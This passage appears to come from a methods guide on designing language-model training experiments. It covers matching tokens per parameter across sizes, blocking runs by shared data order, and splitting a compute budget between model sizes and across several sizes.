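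Models of different sizes that train on the same text differ in tokens per parameter. Every PolyPythias run used about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 21,000 per parameter at 14M and 730 at 410M. To match the 410M ratio, a researcher would have to use 14M checkpoints from around step 5,000 of 143,000. But the learning rate is still near its peak at that point, while in the finished 410M runs it has fallen to a tenth of its peak. A clean comparison needs new small runs that train on less text and complete their own learning-rate schedule, and these would take the least compute of any runs in the study.

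### Sharing the data order across sizes

Blocking means grouping runs that share some source of variation and comparing them only within the group. Models of different sizes can't share initial weights, but they can train on the same text in the same order. Each block would then consist of one small and one large run with the same data order, and the analysis would use the difference between the two.

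How much it helps to share the data order across sizes depends on how much of the seed variance comes from the data order alone. In the character-level models of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, varying both the data order and the initial weights, rather than the initial weights alone, increased the spread between runs' predictions by only about 4%. This suggests that sharing the order would remove little of the variance, though a probe's average accuracy could behave differently. Some of the variance may also arise because a data order suits some initial weights and not others, and sharing the order can't remove that part.

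Blocking also reduces the degrees of freedom, from eight to four with five blocks, which widens the 95% interval by a fifth unless the pairing removes enough variance to compensate. If the spread is equal at the two sizes, the scores within a block have to correlate at more than 0.31 for five blocks to give a narrower interval than ten unrelated runs. With ten blocks, a correlation of 0.14 is enough.

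The worked example shows why the plan has to name the blocks before training starts. If run 1 at size A and run 1 at size B had used the same data order, and likewise for the other four pairs, the differences would be 0.014, 0.009, 0.014, 0.024 and 0.014, which give t = 6.1 and p = 0.004 instead of 0.046. That analysis would be right only if the pairs did share a data order, because otherwise the pairing depends on the arbitrary order in which the table lists the runs. A researcher could get a meaningless t = 19 from the same ten numbers by sorting both rows from lowest to highest before pairing them.

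Giving both sizes the same seed number is not enough to create a block. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) points out that the same seed can have very different effects in different systems. The researcher has to check that the software delivers the same batches at both sizes.

Pairing can work better when the comparison is within one size. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* trained models from three seeds, with and without an extra stage of training. Without the extra stage, the average benchmark score varied by 0.5 points between seeds, but the gain from adding it varied by only 0.2, from 1.7 to 1.9. But on the grammar test BLiMP, the gain ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so the benefit of pairing depends on the measure even within one size.

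Training all the small models before the large ones is worth avoiding, even when shared data order doesn't justify a paired analysis, because a software update halfway through would look like an effect of size. Reveron-Fonseca trained the different networks in a random order within each seed, which requires no extra runs.

### Splitting a fixed budget

With the same amount of text, the compute for a training run grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Suppose the large size costs ten times as much as the small one, and the budget covers 55 small runs. Five runs at each size would use all of it. If the aim is the smallest standard error, the standard formula is:

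> n_A ÷ n_B = (seed standard deviation at A ÷ seed standard deviation at B) × √(cost at B ÷ cost at A)

If a large run takes ten times the compute of a small one and the seed-to-seed spread is the same at both sizes, the best use of a fixed compute budget is about three small runs for every large one. Fifteen small runs and four large ones take the same compute as five of each, and they reduce the variance of the estimated difference between sizes by 21%.

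The gain is smaller than it seems, however, because the spread at the large size is hard to estimate from only four runs. Welch's test accounts for this by using fewer degrees of freedom, which makes the typical 95% interval about as long as with five runs of each size. The unequal split shortens the interval, by about 19%, only if the researcher can assume that the two sizes have equal spread. Since seed variance often changes with size, equal numbers are a sensible default when the large group would otherwise have fewer than about five runs.

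The next choice is how many sizes to include. The following table ignores differences in cost and shows how precisely 20 runs would measure the total change from the smallest size to the largest, assuming a straight line on the logarithmic scale:

| Allocation of 20 runs | Standard error of the total change, in seed standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10 at each end | 0.45 |
| 8 at each end and 4 in the middle | 0.50 |
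| 4 at each of five sizes | 0.63 |
| 1 at each of twenty sizes | 0.74 |

For a fixed number of runs, comparing only two sizes gives the most precise estimate of the change between them, but it can't show whether the change is steady, and anything unusual about either size directly affects the result. Adding a middle size reduces precision only slightly and allows a rough check for whether the trend bends. Five sizes suit a claim about the shape of the trend. A claim about a jump between two neighbouring sizes needs most of the runs at those two sizes. One run at each of twenty sizes shows the shape in the most detail, but can't separate seed variance from real irregularities in the curve.

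The compute budget should include spare runs in case some fail. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help* trained three seeds per condition at up to 3.1 billion parameters, which is uncommon at that scale according to its appendix, but one run at 1.3 billion diverged and left its condition with two. For a question about sizes between 14M and 410M, researchers can use the 50 public PolyPythias runs and only have to run the probes themselves.
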